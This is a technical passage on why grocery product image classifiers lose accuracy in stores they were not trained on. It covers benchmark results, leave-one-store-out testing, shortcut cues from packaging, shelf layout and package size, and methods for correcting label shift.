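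The average also hides large differences between products. ResNet-34 recognised 97.96% of seasonings but only 76.99% of liquors, a group with fewer training images and many similar bottles. The creators sorted all 2,388 products by number of images and averaged the accuracy in groups of ten. Groups with fewer images had lower accuracy, which also varied more from group to group. Common products keep the overall average high because they supply most of the test crops, so the average would fall in a store that sells more of the rare ones.

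Practitioners had noticed the problem by October 2021, when Bono and Klinger gave a PyData conference talk, *Image classification in retail*, about their experience of putting a grocery classifier into a working store. In their abstract, they list distribution shift among the difficulties and write that it occurs even in "very similar" new settings. The abstract contains no figures.

### Unitail's test in other stores

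The following year, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported results for new stores in *Unitail*, though for detection rather than classification. They used nearly all the photographs in SKU-110K as their "origin domain", including 2,940 for testing. They also collected a second test set of 500 photographs from different stores, with several types of camera, new camera angles and new product categories. A detector had to draw a four-cornered outline around the front of each product but did not have to name it.

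They scored each detector by mean average precision (mAP), which rises when the detector finds more of the products and draws fewer wrong outlines. An outline counts as right only if it overlaps the true one by enough, and the score averages over requirements from 50% to 95% overlap. To rank the detectors, they combined the two test sets with a geometric mean:

combined score = √(mAP in origin domain × mAP in other stores)

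The geometric mean penalises a detector that does well on only one set. A detector that scores 80 on one set and 20 on the other has an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 40, while one that scores 50 on both gets 50 by either measure.

| Detector | Origin domain | Other stores | Loss | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCENet | 36.8 | 27.9 | 8.9 | 32.0 |
| PANet | 40.5 | 30.3 | 10.2 | 35.0 |
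| PSENet | 45.3 | 34.4 | 10.9 | 39.4 |
| DBNet | 51.0 | 40.3 | 10.7 | 45.3 |
| RIDet | 51.2 | 40.8 | 10.4 | 45.7 |
| Gliding Vertex | 52.3 | 40.5 | 11.8 | 46.0 |
| RSDet | 51.4 | 41.4 | 10.0 | 46.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 57.3 | 48.0 | 9.3 | 52.4 |
| RetailDet, smaller network | 58.7 | 50.9 | 7.8 | 54.7 |
| RetailDet, larger network | 60.3 | 54.1 | 6.2 | 57.1 |

All ten lost between 6 and 12 points. These losses were so similar that the geometric and ordinary averages are always within half a point of each other, so the choice of mean made little difference. Having two tests did matter. Gliding Vertex beat RSDet by 0.9 points in the origin domain but lost to it by 0.9 in the other stores. For RetailDet, Chen and colleagues' own detector, a larger network added only 1.6 points in the origin domain but 3.2 in the other stores. A developer who saw only the origin-domain results might have decided against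 the larger network.

Even when an overlap of 50% was enough for an outline to count as correct, the smaller RetailDet fell from 91.6 to 80.6, so slightly misplaced corners don't explain the whole drop. This suggests that it also missed more products or drew more outlines where there was no product. The drop is compatible with the good performance Tonioni and colleagues reported for their detector in new stores, since a detector can lose ten points and still find most of the packs on a shelf.

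Chen and colleagues conclude that the losses confirm a domain shift between stores. But their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the store from other changes, because the cameras, angles, product categories and shelf density also differed. The origin test set has about 147 labelled products per photograph, compared with about 74 in the other test set. To isolate the effect of the store, someone would have to photograph the new stores with the same phones, from the same distance and angle, and compare only the categories that both sets contain.

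The origin domain also differs greatly from a single store A. Goldman and colleagues had used dozens of paid photographers with their own phones, so the detectors were trained on photos taken in a wide range of conditions, and they still lost accuracy. A detector trained on photos from one store might lose more. The table does not directly show how much accuracy a classifier would lose.

### Eight Indian stores in 2026

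Newer datasets tend to include more information about where their photographs come from, but few have a held-out store. *Retail-YU* (Baz, 2025) contains about 103,000 images of 1,505 products, divided into shelf photographs and one web image per product. This split suits the studio-to-shelf comparison of earlier years. *A real-world framework for automated product recognition and catalog generation* (Sah, Mathew and Dayananda, 2026) reports separate results for each of the eight Indian stores in its Grocer-Help dataset. The dataset's 13,771 images show about 4,000 products, grouped by brand into 349 classes, so its labels are coarser than SKUs. The system both locates the packs and identifies their brands. The scores below are again mAP at 50% overlap.

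| Store | Classes | Training images | Test images | mAP | mAP with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 176 | 2,050 | 220 | 74.3 | 74.2 |
| II | 231 | 1,250 | 170 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| III | 207 | 1,400 | 180 | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| IV | 181 | 881 | 110 | 64.2 | 66.2 |
| V | 178 | 886 | 115 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| VI | 157 | 540 | 80 | 62.4 | 63.2 |
| VII | 98 | 514 | 78 | 71.3 | 74.1 |
| VIII | 106 | 500 | 75 | 63.5 | 64.2 |

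Every store supplied training images, so none of these scores measures how well a model works in a store it wasn't trained on. Sah and colleagues appear to have trained a separate model for each store, judging by the training counts, although they also write of a single model. Either way, some stores in the table are harder than others even when the system has trained on their photographs, with scores differing by up to 12 points. Neither the number of classes nor the number of training images explains the order. Store II has the most classes but one of the higher scores, and the score for store VII is higher than for store III despite far fewer training images.

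After looking through the photographs, Sah and colleagues attributed store I's high score to tidier shelves and more products in boxes. The cameras may also have contributed, since the team used two for store I, another for store II and another for store IV. With as few as 75 test images in a store, some of the spread in scores is also due to chance.

A second experiment used the same set of stores but changed the type of photograph. On 269 photographs of shelves from a distance, a model trained on other distant photographs scored 53.3, and one trained on close-ups scored 22.0. That 31-point gap is more than twice the largest difference between stores. Distance may not account for all of it, because the distant training photographs contained about twice as many labelled packs. The gap was much smaller on close-ups, where the model trained on close-ups scored 61.7 and the one trained on distant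 photographs scored 52.0. If a chain changes from phones to ceiling cameras when it opens a new store, the camera position could easily matter more than the store.

The results also match the finding in *RP2K* about rare products. When Sah and colleagues trained and tested on both types of store photograph, classes with more than 1,000 training examples scored 76.9 and those with fewer than 500 scored 24.3. This matters for any test that leaves out a store, because some of the omitted store's products may have few or no examples in the other stores.

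### How to leave out one store at a time

A developer with photographs from only a few stores can't afford to set aside half of them for testing. Leave-one-store-out testing uses every store for both purposes, at different times. With five stores, it works as follows:

1. Label every photograph with its store, and copy that label to every crop from the photograph. Count repeat visits to a store as the same store.
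2. Choose one store and remove all its photographs from the training data.
3. Train a new classifier on the other four stores, beginning from the same pretrained network each time. A network left over from an earlier round has already trained on the held-out store.
4. Make all choices about settings, such as when to stop training, using the four source stores alone. If possible, hold out one of these as well for that purpose.
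5. Test the classifier on all labelled crops from the held-out store. Count unknown products as errors, and report their share separately.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until each store has been the held-out store once.
7. Report all five accuracies, along with their mean and spread. Then train the final classifier on all five stores.

Step 5 affects local goods most. If only one of the five stores sells a certain village butter, that butter becomes an unknown product when the store is held out.

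With two stores, researchers can test settings from each store in the other. *Analyzing the Shopping Journey* (2026) reports such a test for software that uses shoppers' paths through a shop to work out when they are browsing a shelf. Settings from the first store gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84 in the second, and settings from the second gave 0.87 in the first. The test involved no product images, and two scores are too few for a useful estimate of performance in a third store.

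### What five held-out stores can predict

Suppose the five accuracies are 92%, 88%, 81%, 90% and 74%. Their mean, ā, is 85%. The deviations from the mean are 7, 3, −4, 5 and −11 points, and their squares add up to 220. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of stores, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation, s, of 7.4 points.

A developer might want to know the average accuracy over all the stores that the chain could choose. The 95% interval for that average is

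ā ± t · s / √n = 85 ± 2.78 × 7.4 / √5 ≈ 85 ± 9

Here n is the number of stores. The value of t, from Student's t-distribution, is 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96 because five stores give only a rough estimate of the spread. The average accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%.

The manager of the next store has a different question, which is how well the classifier will do in that one store. The interval for a single further store must include the differences between stores as well as the uncertainty about the average:

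ā ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n) = 85 ± 2.78 × 7.4 × 1.10 ≈ 85 ± 23

The predicted range for the next store's accuracy runs from 62% to 108%. The formula is only a rough guide here because it assumes a bell-shaped distribution, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Even so, after five tests averaging 85%, an accuracy in the sixties in the next store would not be very surprising.

Testing on more stores improves the estimate of the mean much more than the prediction for one further store. If 20 stores had the same standard deviation, the interval for the mean would shrink to about 3.5 points either way, but the interval for one further store would still be about 16 points either way, because the stores would differ just as much. More photographs per store would barely change either interval, because with 1,000 independent crops from each store, sampling error in a single store's accuracy has a standard deviation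 of only about one point.

Both intervals assume that the tested stores are like a random sample of the stores where the chain will use the classifier. Results from five city-centre shops are a poor guide to accuracy in a hypermarket, even if the interval is narrow. The five results are also not fully independent, since any two of the five classifiers share three source stores. Each classifier was trained on four stores, while the final one will be trained on five and may do slightly better.

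The overall accuracy also depends on how a developer averages. If the store with 74% accuracy supplied 6,000 crops and the other four supplied 1,000 each, pooling all the crops would give 79.5% instead of 85%. The 85% is the mean of the five stores' accuracies, which is usually more useful for predicting accuracy at a new store because it weights each store equally rather than by its number of crops.

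Comparing two classifiers is easier than predicting the accuracy of one. Suppose a second classifier scores 94%, 89%, 84%, 91% and 79% on the same five held-out stores. Its mean is 87.4%, which is 2.4 points higher than the first classifier's. Each mean is uncertain by several points, but the difference is less uncertain, because hard stores are hard for both classifiers and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared difficulty. The second classifier did better in every store, by 2, 1, 3, 1 and 5 points. The 95% interval for the average of these differences is about 2.4 ± 2.1 points, so the advantage is probably real.

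The same shared difficulty could also explain the 74% accuracy in the worst store. That store might be unlike the other four, or it might have crumpled packets and bad lighting that would cause errors in any classifier. To find out, the developer can photograph it on two dates, add the first set to the training data and test on the second. If accuracy is still only 76%, the store's photographs are hard to classify and adding more of them will help little. If it rises to 91%, most of the problem was the lack of training photographs from that store.

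## How packaging, shelf arrangement and package size cause repeated errors, from 2017

A classifier that does badly in a new store tends to repeat its errors. For example, it might get most of a shelf right but give every carton of one soy drink the same wrong name. Such errors often come from a cue, a feature of the crop that helped to predict the product in the source store but is associated with a different product in the target store. Researchers call a cue a shortcut when it is unrelated to the product itself, such as a tray or a price tag.

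### How a useful cue turns into an error

In an invented example, a brand sells oat and soy drinks in similar cartons. Staff in store A keep 90% of the oat cartons in blue trays, but only 10% of the soy cartons, so a blue tray is nine times as common around oat as around soy. If the two drinks are equally common, and the tray and the print are independent clues, their odds multiply:

odds of oat against soy = odds from the print × odds from the tray

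In store B, the soy cartons are the ones in blue trays. The print on a slightly blurred soy carton might favour soy by 3 to 1, so the odds of oat drink from the print alone are 1/3. The classifier still multiplies these odds by 9 for the blue tray, as it learned to do in store A, which gives odds of 3. It therefore labels the carton oat drink with 75% confidence, and it makes the same error on every similar carton in those trays.

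A test in store A would not reveal the problem, because there the tray makes the classifier more accurate. Taking more photographs in store B doesn't help much. Suppose a classifier chooses between two names and gets 20% of crops wrong. A majority vote over three photographs of each pack would cut the error rate to about 10% if the errors were random, but would leave it at 20% if the same packs were wrong in every photograph.

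Böhlen (2021), in *Classification, Slippage, Failure and Discovery*, describes one of the few published tests of a grocery classifier in stores other than the one it was trained on. Böhlen collected several thousand images in three stores in western New York, trained a small network on the images from one store and tested it on those from the other two. The network chose among only five categories: beverages, canned goods, cereals, snacks and cleaning items. Its accuracy was about 90%, but it did much worse on beverages and canned goods. Böhlen prints ten results for canned goods, and six are wrong. The network labelled four of those six "beverages", one with 99.99% confidence.

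Böhlen checked the images and found that these two categories varied considerably between the stores in arrangement, size and shape. A store with less affluent customers mostly stocked large cans of uniform size, while one with wealthier customers sold small ones. This fits the idea that the network had learned what canned goods look like in one store. But Böhlen did not test arrangement and size separately, and gives no accuracy for new photographs from the first store, so we don't know how far accuracy fell.

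### New packs for old products

In the talk *Item Recognition in Retail*, Datar (2023), an engineer at the convenience chain 7-Eleven, listed packaging changes among five main challenges. A network learns whichever features separate the products in its training set, and these are often large areas of colour rather than small print. If the decaffeinated coffee is the only one in a red jar in store A, the classifier can identify it by colour alone. When store B stocks the ordinary coffee in a red Christmas jar, the classifier is likely to label it decaffeinated. Redesigning a whole brand can cause several such errors at once, because the flavours often change colour together.

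Labels in different languages cause a milder version of the problem. A milk carton for the Belgian market might have Dutch on one face and French on the other. If a shop in Ghent turns the Dutch face forward and a shop in Liège turns the French face forward, the same carton has different words in the two sets of crops. The logo and colours may still identify the brand, but the words that distinguish semi-skimmed from full-fat milk are in a different language.

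Own brands that imitate a market leader are hard to distinguish from it in any store, and the errors can be mostly in one direction. *ARC* (2021) reports an example of one-way errors from a checkout system that photographs single items on a conveyor belt under a hood. The network had an overall accuracy of 91.7%, but it often mistook item 87 for item 2 and never mistook item 2 for anything else. These items may not be a leader and an imitation, and the shop and camera stayed the same. If a classifier mistakes an own brand for the leader in this way, a shelf audit will overcount the leader, especially in stores that give the own brand more space.

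General vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also have trouble with unusual packaging. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) includes a photograph of a Yoplait yogurt with a pink top and an awareness ribbon. GPT described it as an aluminium can, Gemini as a Godiva chocolate and Llama as a red can. GPT and Gemini correctly identified the flavour of a box of Quaker instant oatmeal, but Llama called it Quaker Old Fashioned Oats. The study is about poor image quality, so the special packaging may only partly explain the yogurt errors.

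To isolate the effect of packaging, a developer can photograph the old and new packs in the same place on the same shelf, with the same camera and neighbouring products. Suppose the classifier identifies the old pack correctly at 47 of 50 places and the new one at 29. The change of pack caused the fall of 36 percentage points. If 17 of the 21 errors on the new pack are "decaffeinated", the developer also knows that the new design resembles the decaffeinated product's colours, and can add photographs of both products to the training set.

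### Household products in different countries

Moving to another country usually changes more than moving to another store. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial cloud services, on Dollar Street, a dataset of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. They counted an answer as correct if any of a system's first five guesses matched the label.

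Average accuracy was about 15 points higher for items photographed in the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso, and about 10 points higher for the richest homes than for the poorest. The systems also made the same mistakes. For example, all six guessed "food" first for soap in a Nepalese home. From the photographs, DeVries and colleagues suggested two causes: some products, such as dish soap, look different from place to place, and others, such as toothbrushes in homes without bathrooms, appear in unfamiliar surroundings.

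Newer models are more accurate, but large gaps between income levels remain. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports Dollar Street results for a family of models that match images to text. The largest gap in accuracy was 28 to 33 points, depending on the version, which was only 0.2 to 1.6 points smaller than for the same versions of the preceding family. These figures are not comparable with the 10 points in 2019, because the tests score answers differently. *STAMP* (2026) found that better models improve accuracy for all income groups, but by more points for high-income households.

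Training data may explain part of the gap. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) analysed captions about 20 common things, such as houses and roads, in three large image-text collections, and found that the collections cover some regions much better than others. The labels are another problem. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that an average of 38% of the Dollar Street images in each topic did not show the object the topic names, although they relied on GPT-4o to judge this. For example, a photograph from Malawi labelled "toothpaste" shows charcoal, which people there use to clean their teeth.

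When Nwatu and colleagues relabelled the images by function, such as "cleaning teeth", the income gap for CLIP, an older image-text model, narrowed by a median of 6 points. Part of the original gap was therefore concept shift, a difference in what the labels mean.

None of these tests compares one packaged product in two designs. They change the country, the home and often the object itself, so a 15-point gap between countries is little help in estimating how much accuracy would drop after a cereal box was redesigned. The annotation method in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) is more useful to a retailer. Annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical images of the same class and noted how it differed, for example in pose, style, size or what blocked the view. Staff could compare each misnamed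 crop with three crops of the right product from the source store in the same way. They should also check some correctly named crops, because a difference that is equally common in both groups probably isn't causing the errors.

### Price tags, neighbours and planograms

A crop usually contains more than the product. If it extends past the pack on every side by 10% of the pack's width or height, the surroundings fill 31% of the crop. They may include parts of neighbouring packs, the shelf edge and a price tag. Neighbouring packs help identify a product because, as *RP2K* notes, a shelf photograph usually contains only one type of product. A blurred box between two teas is probably tea, but that inference is weaker in a store that shelves tea and coffee together.

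A price tag can also look like part of a product. *Product recognition in store shelves as a sub-graph isomorphism problem* (Tonioni and Di Stefano, 2017) shows a shelf where green "bio" symbols appear both on the packs and beside the price tags. The paper's first recognition step found products where there were only tags. A chain that prints no such symbol on its tags would not have this problem.

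Tonioni and Di Stefano removed these errors by using the planogram. Their system works in three steps:

1. Match distinctive points in the shelf photograph to packshots. This gives a list of products and their positions, some of them wrong.
2. Link each detected pack to its nearest neighbours in up to eight directions, and compare the resulting network of links with the planogram. Each possible match between a detected pack and a place in the planogram gets a score, the share of that place's neighbours that also agree. Accept the best match, raise the scores of the neighbours that agree with it, and continue until all remaining scores are below 0.25. Discard the packs that are left.
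3. For each place in the planogram that is still empty, look for the expected product at the expected position. If it isn't there, report it as missing or misplaced.

The test used 70 photographs of mostly boxed goods, with 872 packs in total. The second step raised precision, the share of detections that were right, from about 78% to 98%. Recall, the share of visible packs that the system found, fell from 75% to 74%. The third step raised recall to about 90% but lowered precision to about 90%.

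These figures depend on having the right planogram. Tonioni and Di Stefano drew up an ideal planogram for each test photograph, so most packs had the neighbours shown in it. Even then, the second step discarded one correct detection in their examples because only one of its neighbours matched the planogram.

Using store A's planogram in store B would cause many more such errors. If store B keeps a coffee among different products, none of its neighbours match the planogram, so its score is 0 and the system discards a correct detection. In the third step, the system then looks for the coffee where store A keeps it and reports it as missing, although it is in the photograph. The system might also accept a similar coffee that store B keeps there.

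This kind of error is easy to correct if the retailer has a planogram for store B, because the system reads the planogram from a file and needs no retraining. An assumed arrangement is harder to change when it is part of the program. Tonioni and Di Stefano describe an earlier system with hand-written rules, such as one that puts conditioners to the right of shampoos. If a network has learned the same pattern from photographs, developers can't simply delete it and may have to retrain the network on other arrangements.

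### Experiments that change the background

Better evidence on backgrounds comes from outside retail. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used images from camera traps, which photograph passing animals from a fixed position, so the background at each location hardly changes. They trained a network on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs taken at the same locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region.

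| Images | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping more than halved the error rate in both places, but even with cropping, the rate more than doubled at new locations. Retail systems crop their images too, so this suggests that cropping alone will not remove the effect of a new store. Besides the background, camera types, lighting and the mix of species also varied by location, although the overall species mix was similar in the two tests. *WildIng* (2026) uses these photographs and others from the African savanna to study larger geographic shifts.

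Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background more strictly. They cut objects out of photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs and vehicles, and pasted them onto backgrounds from photographs of the same class in one test set and of random classes in another. ResNet-50, a standard network, correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of those with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those with random-class backgrounds.

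The first drop, of 13.9 points, probably comes mostly from the cutting and pasting, and only the remaining 6 points measure the effect of losing the right kind of background. The equivalent loss was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained only on the nine classes.

Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone chose the right class 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Training on objects with random backgrounds made networks less dependent on the background and raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points, but lowered accuracy on the original photographs. A developer of a grocery classifier faces a similar choice, because a cue that causes errors in store B may still be useful in store A.

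Bersch, Tran and Roig reported a finer version of this experiment in *How Far Is Too Far?* (November 2026). They tested 35 models on objects placed against backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. Accuracy fell steadily as the background became less related, by 9 to 19 points over the whole range. Black, white or noisy backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs.

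The decline came mostly from natural scenes, whereas in human environments accuracy more often rose as the background became less related. These figures may not apply to a supermarket shelf, which is a human environment and surrounds each product with very similar ones.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models and found that even the best often rely on misleading associations. Further training on synthetic examples helped with associations that the models had not seen before, but lowered their overall performance. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), such models may rely on the background even when the object is absent. In a store, a model could therefore name a product when shown an empty space on the shelf.

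The results of Xiao and colleagues and of Bersch and colleagues suggest a more careful test for shops than blacking out the background, which makes a crop look unnatural. A developer can cut out a pack and paste it first onto surroundings from another crop of the same product in store A, then onto surroundings from store B. Both versions are edited in the same way, so the difference between the classifier's scores on them is the effect of the surroundings.

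A heat map, which marks the parts of an image that influenced the answer, is less conclusive. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives the example of a model that mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah even though it focuses on the animal. Similarly, a classifier can focus on a yogurt pot and still get the flavour wrong.

### Putting every product in every position

Rearranging the shelf is another way to separate a product's effect from that of its surroundings. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) does this with ShelfSight, a set of computer-rendered shelves with 12 products each. It uses a Latin square, 12 arrangements in which each product occupies each position once. Because every product occupies the same positions, the differences that remain after averaging over the arrangements come from the products.

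In ShelfSight's main task, vision-language models choose the product a shopper would buy. In a smaller reading test, three commercial models found a named product in more than 90% of front views, and they read the bottom shelf about as well as the top one. But when choosing, they favoured products near the top of the image much more strongly than people do, so position affected their preferences more than their reading. The test provides little evidence about a fixed classifier that receives one crop at a time, but a developer could test one with the same design.

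The design needs one change to test neighbours. ShelfSight's Latin square is cyclic, which means that each arrangement moves all the products along by a fixed step. A product reaches every position but keeps the same neighbours, except where a shelf ends. The following invented example avoids this for four yogurts:

| Arrangement | First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
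| 1 | Strawberry | Raspberry | Peach | Cherry |
| 2 | Raspberry | Cherry | Strawberry | Peach |
| 3 | Cherry | Peach | Raspberry | Strawberry |
| 4 | Peach | Strawberry | Cherry | Raspberry |

Each flavour stands once in each position, and once directly to the left of each of the other flavours. If the classifier misidentifies the cherry yogurt only when it stands next to raspberry, the neighbour is probably the cause. If it misidentifies whichever flavour is in the first position, the shelf edge or the lighting there is more likely to be the cause. One photograph of each arrangement is not enough to be sure, so the developer should repeat the set with other packs.

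### Why two package sizes look alike

A photograph does not record size directly. For a simple camera, the height of a bottle in the image is

h = f · H / d

where H is the bottle's real height, d is its distance from the camera and f is a constant that depends on the lens. A 500 ml bottle has 1.52 times the volume of a 330 ml one. If they have the same shape, it is taller by only the cube root of 1.52, or about 15%. The large bottle at 115 cm therefore looks the same size as the small one at 100 cm.

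When two sizes of a product stand side by side, the shelf photograph shows which is larger, but resizing the crops hides the difference. If the printed volume is illegible, the classifier can distinguish the sizes only by shape and small differences in design. Shape helps when the larger pack is taller but no wider, as with many drinks cans, unless the software stretches every crop into a square. Without such clues, the classifier can only predict the more common size, as in the earlier cola example, and it gets every pack of the other size wrong.

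Srivastava and Kumar (2021), in *Machine Learning approaches to do size based reasoning on Retail Shelf objects*, tried to infer a pack's size by comparing it with neighbouring products, because the printed quantity is unreadable in photographs of whole shelves. One network detects each pack and draws a rectangle around it, and a second identifies the brand. A separate model for each brand estimates the size from the rectangle's proportions and its area relative to every other rectangle in the photograph. These ratios stay about the same when the camera moves closer.

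Srivastava and Kumar compared two versions. The first sorts the ratios into fixed ranges and passes them to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The second uses bell curves to describe the ratios typical of each size next to each neighbouring brand, and a neural network then averages the evidence from all the neighbours. The two were about equally accurate for brands with clearly separated packs and well-drawn rectangles, but the neural network did better when many rectangles were inaccurate. They report the accuracies only as charts for individual brands. They also assume that the earlier steps find every pack and name every brand correctly, so a complete system would do worse.

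This method depends on what else the store sells. Suppose the front of a small shampoo bottle measures 80 cm² and the front of a large one measures 120 cm². In store A, they always sit beside a conditioner measuring 100 cm², so the ratios are 0.8 for the small shampoo and 1.2 for the large one. Store B sells the conditioner only in a family size of 150 cm². There, the large shampoo has a ratio of 120 / 150 = 0.8, so the system misclassifies it as small.

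Missing neighbours are also a problem. The XGBoost version has a blank for each brand missing from the photograph, so it has little information in a store with few familiar products. If a photograph shows only one size of one product, all the area ratios are close to 1, so they can't be used to tell which size it is.

A more reliable reference would have a known size in every store. Tonioni and Di Stefano note that retailers' databases contain product dimensions. If the software had the conditioner's area in store B, 150 cm², it could multiply by 0.8 to get 120 cm², the area of the large shampoo. But it would first have to recognise which size of conditioner was on the shelf.

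*Retail Product Classification*, by Budimir, Tolja and colleagues, proposes estimating a bottle's size by comparing its measurements with those of its cap, because caps are all about the same size. This method doesn't need neighbouring products for comparison, but it works only for bottles, and a different style of cap in another store could cause new errors.

A depth camera measures the distance d to each point, so the formula gives the real height H without a reference. In *Fit to Measure*, Chiatti, Motta and colleagues (2020) used one on a robot that inspects an office. They had earlier analysed the robot's mistakes and found that considering size could in principle have helped with 74% of them. But these were mistakes such as confusing a paper cup with a rubbish bin. Telling a 330 ml bottle from a 500 ml one of the same shape requires much more precision, because a 15% error in the distance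 is enough to confuse them. Datar also lists detection with depth cameras among 7-Eleven's solutions, but gives no results.

To find out how many errors are due to size, a developer can score the same test twice, first requiring the exact product and then accepting any size of the right brand and flavour. If accuracy rises from 78% to 93%, size errors account for 15 percentage points. This requires labels that record size separately, as RP2K's labels do.

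### Typical confusions and how to test for them

Each test below changes one thing and keeps the classifier the same. Where possible, the camera and lighting should stay the same too.

| Difference between stores | Typical confusion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned or promotional pack | The pack gets the name of a product with similar colours | Photograph old and new packs in the same place |
| Label in another language | Right brand, wrong variety | Photograph both language versions in the same place |
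| Own brand that imitates a leader | The own brand gets the leader's name, but rarely the reverse | Swap the two packs and count errors in each direction |
| Trays, shelf edges and price tags | The pack gets the name of a product that had those surroundings in the source store | Paste the same pack onto surroundings from each store |
| Different neighbours | The pack gets the name of a product that usually stood beside those neighbours | Rearrange the shelf so that each product stands next to every other |
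| Different planogram | The system discards correct detections and reports visible products as missing | Run the system with the old planogram, the new one and none |
| Different package sizes | Right brand and flavour, wrong size | Score the exact product, then accept any size |
| Different products beside each size | The large pack becomes "small", or the reverse | Keep the pack in place and change the size of its neighbours |

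## Different product mixes and unknown products, from 2018

A classifier can do worse in a new store even if every pack looks exactly as it did in the old one, because it learns how common each product is in the source store as well as what the product looks like. This rarely matters for a sharp picture of a distinctive pack. But when two packs look alike, the classifier tends to predict the one that was more common in the source store, which may be rare in the target store.

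### How best sellers win the close calls

A network's scores for a crop add up to one. After training, they approximate the probability of each product given that crop, which by Bayes' rule depends on the product's share in store A:

P_A(y | x) = P(x | y) · P_A(y) / P_A(x)

Suppose a brand sells regular and sugar-free cola in similar cans, and 80% of its cans in store A are regular. If a crop is too blurred to tell the two apart, a classifier trained on store A's products gives regular a score of 0.80. The answer "regular" is usually right in store A but usually wrong in store B, where only 40% of the brand's cans are regular.

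The shares also affect clearer crops. A score of 0.70 for regular means odds of 2.3 to 1, but regular cans are four times as common as sugar-free ones in store A, so the image alone favors sugar-free by about 1.7 to 1.

If the retailer knows store B's shares, it can correct the scores without retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula:

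P_B(y | x) = w(y) · P_A(y | x) / Σ_j w(j) · P_A(j | x), where w(y) = P_B(y) / P_A(y)

The weight is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 for regular and 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 for sugar-free. Multiplying the crop's scores of 0.70 and 0.30 by these weights gives 0.35 and 0.90, and dividing by their sum gives 0.28 and 0.72. The label changes to sugar-free, as it does for every crop that scored between 0.50 and 0.86 for regular.

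For a shelf audit, the retailer needs each product's share of the image crops. Sales records are an imperfect source for these shares, because a product that sells quickly may have few packs on the shelf.

### Estimating the new shares from unlabelled photographs

Developers can estimate the shares from the classifier's answers in store B, if they allow for its usual errors. They measure those errors on labelled crops from store A that they kept out of training. The table of results, called a confusion matrix, shows how often the classifier gives each name to each product.

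Suppose it calls 90% of regular cans and 20% of sugar-free cans "regular". In store B, it calls 48% of the crops regular. If q is the true share of regular cans there, then

0.90q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.48

and q = 0.28 / 0.70 = 40%. Simply counting the answers would give 48%, because more sugar-free cans get the name "regular" (12% of all crops) than the reverse (4%).

With k products there are k such equations, one for each name i that the classifier can give:

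P_B(ŷ = i) = Σ_j P_A(ŷ = i | y = j) · P_B(y = j)

Here ŷ is the classifier's answer. Saerens and colleagues already described this as the standard procedure in 2002. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, rediscovered it, and found out after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966. Their main additions were a proof that the estimate approaches the true shares as the number of images grows, and a limit on its error. They make three assumptions:

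1. Each product looks the same in both stores, so the classifier makes the same errors on it.
2. Every product in store B also occurs in the source data.
3. The confusion matrix is invertible, which means that the equations have exactly one solution.

The method works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as these conditions hold. Lipton and colleagues then retrain the classifier, multiplying each training image's error by its product's weight. In the cola example, a mistake on a sugar-free can would count six times as much as one on a regular can.

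The method that Saerens and colleagues proposed uses the scores themselves, which contain more information than the final answers. It is a form of expectation maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between guessing missing labels and updating an estimate:

1. Start with the shares in store A.
2. Correct every store B crop's scores with the weight formula, using the current estimate of the shares.
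3. Average the corrected scores over all the crops. The averages are the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Each round either raises the probability of the observed crops under the estimated shares or leaves it unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the same steps for modern neural networks.

In the cola example, suppose the classifier gives regular a score of 0.95 on the 48% of crops it calls regular and 0.33 on the other 52%. The estimate starts at 80%, and the first average is 63%. The next rounds give 51%, 46% and 43%, and the estimate settles at 40%, the same as with the confusion matrix. The correction changes only the labels of close calls, so no label changes in this simplified case, where the score of 0.95 falls only to 0.75.

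The two methods can disagree on real data. EM needs reasonably accurate probabilities from the classifier, whereas the confusion matrix method needs only its predicted classes. Saerens and colleagues compared the methods on three two-class medical datasets. They trained small networks on equal numbers of examples from each class, then tested them on data where one class made up 20%.

| Data | Share by EM | Share by confusion matrix | Accuracy before | After EM | After confusion matrix | With true shares |
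|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |

Correction helped most where the classes were hard to tell apart. On the breast cancer data, the network was already right 91% of the time, so there were few borderline predictions to change. EM usually estimated the shares better, but this made little difference to accuracy except on the diabetes data.

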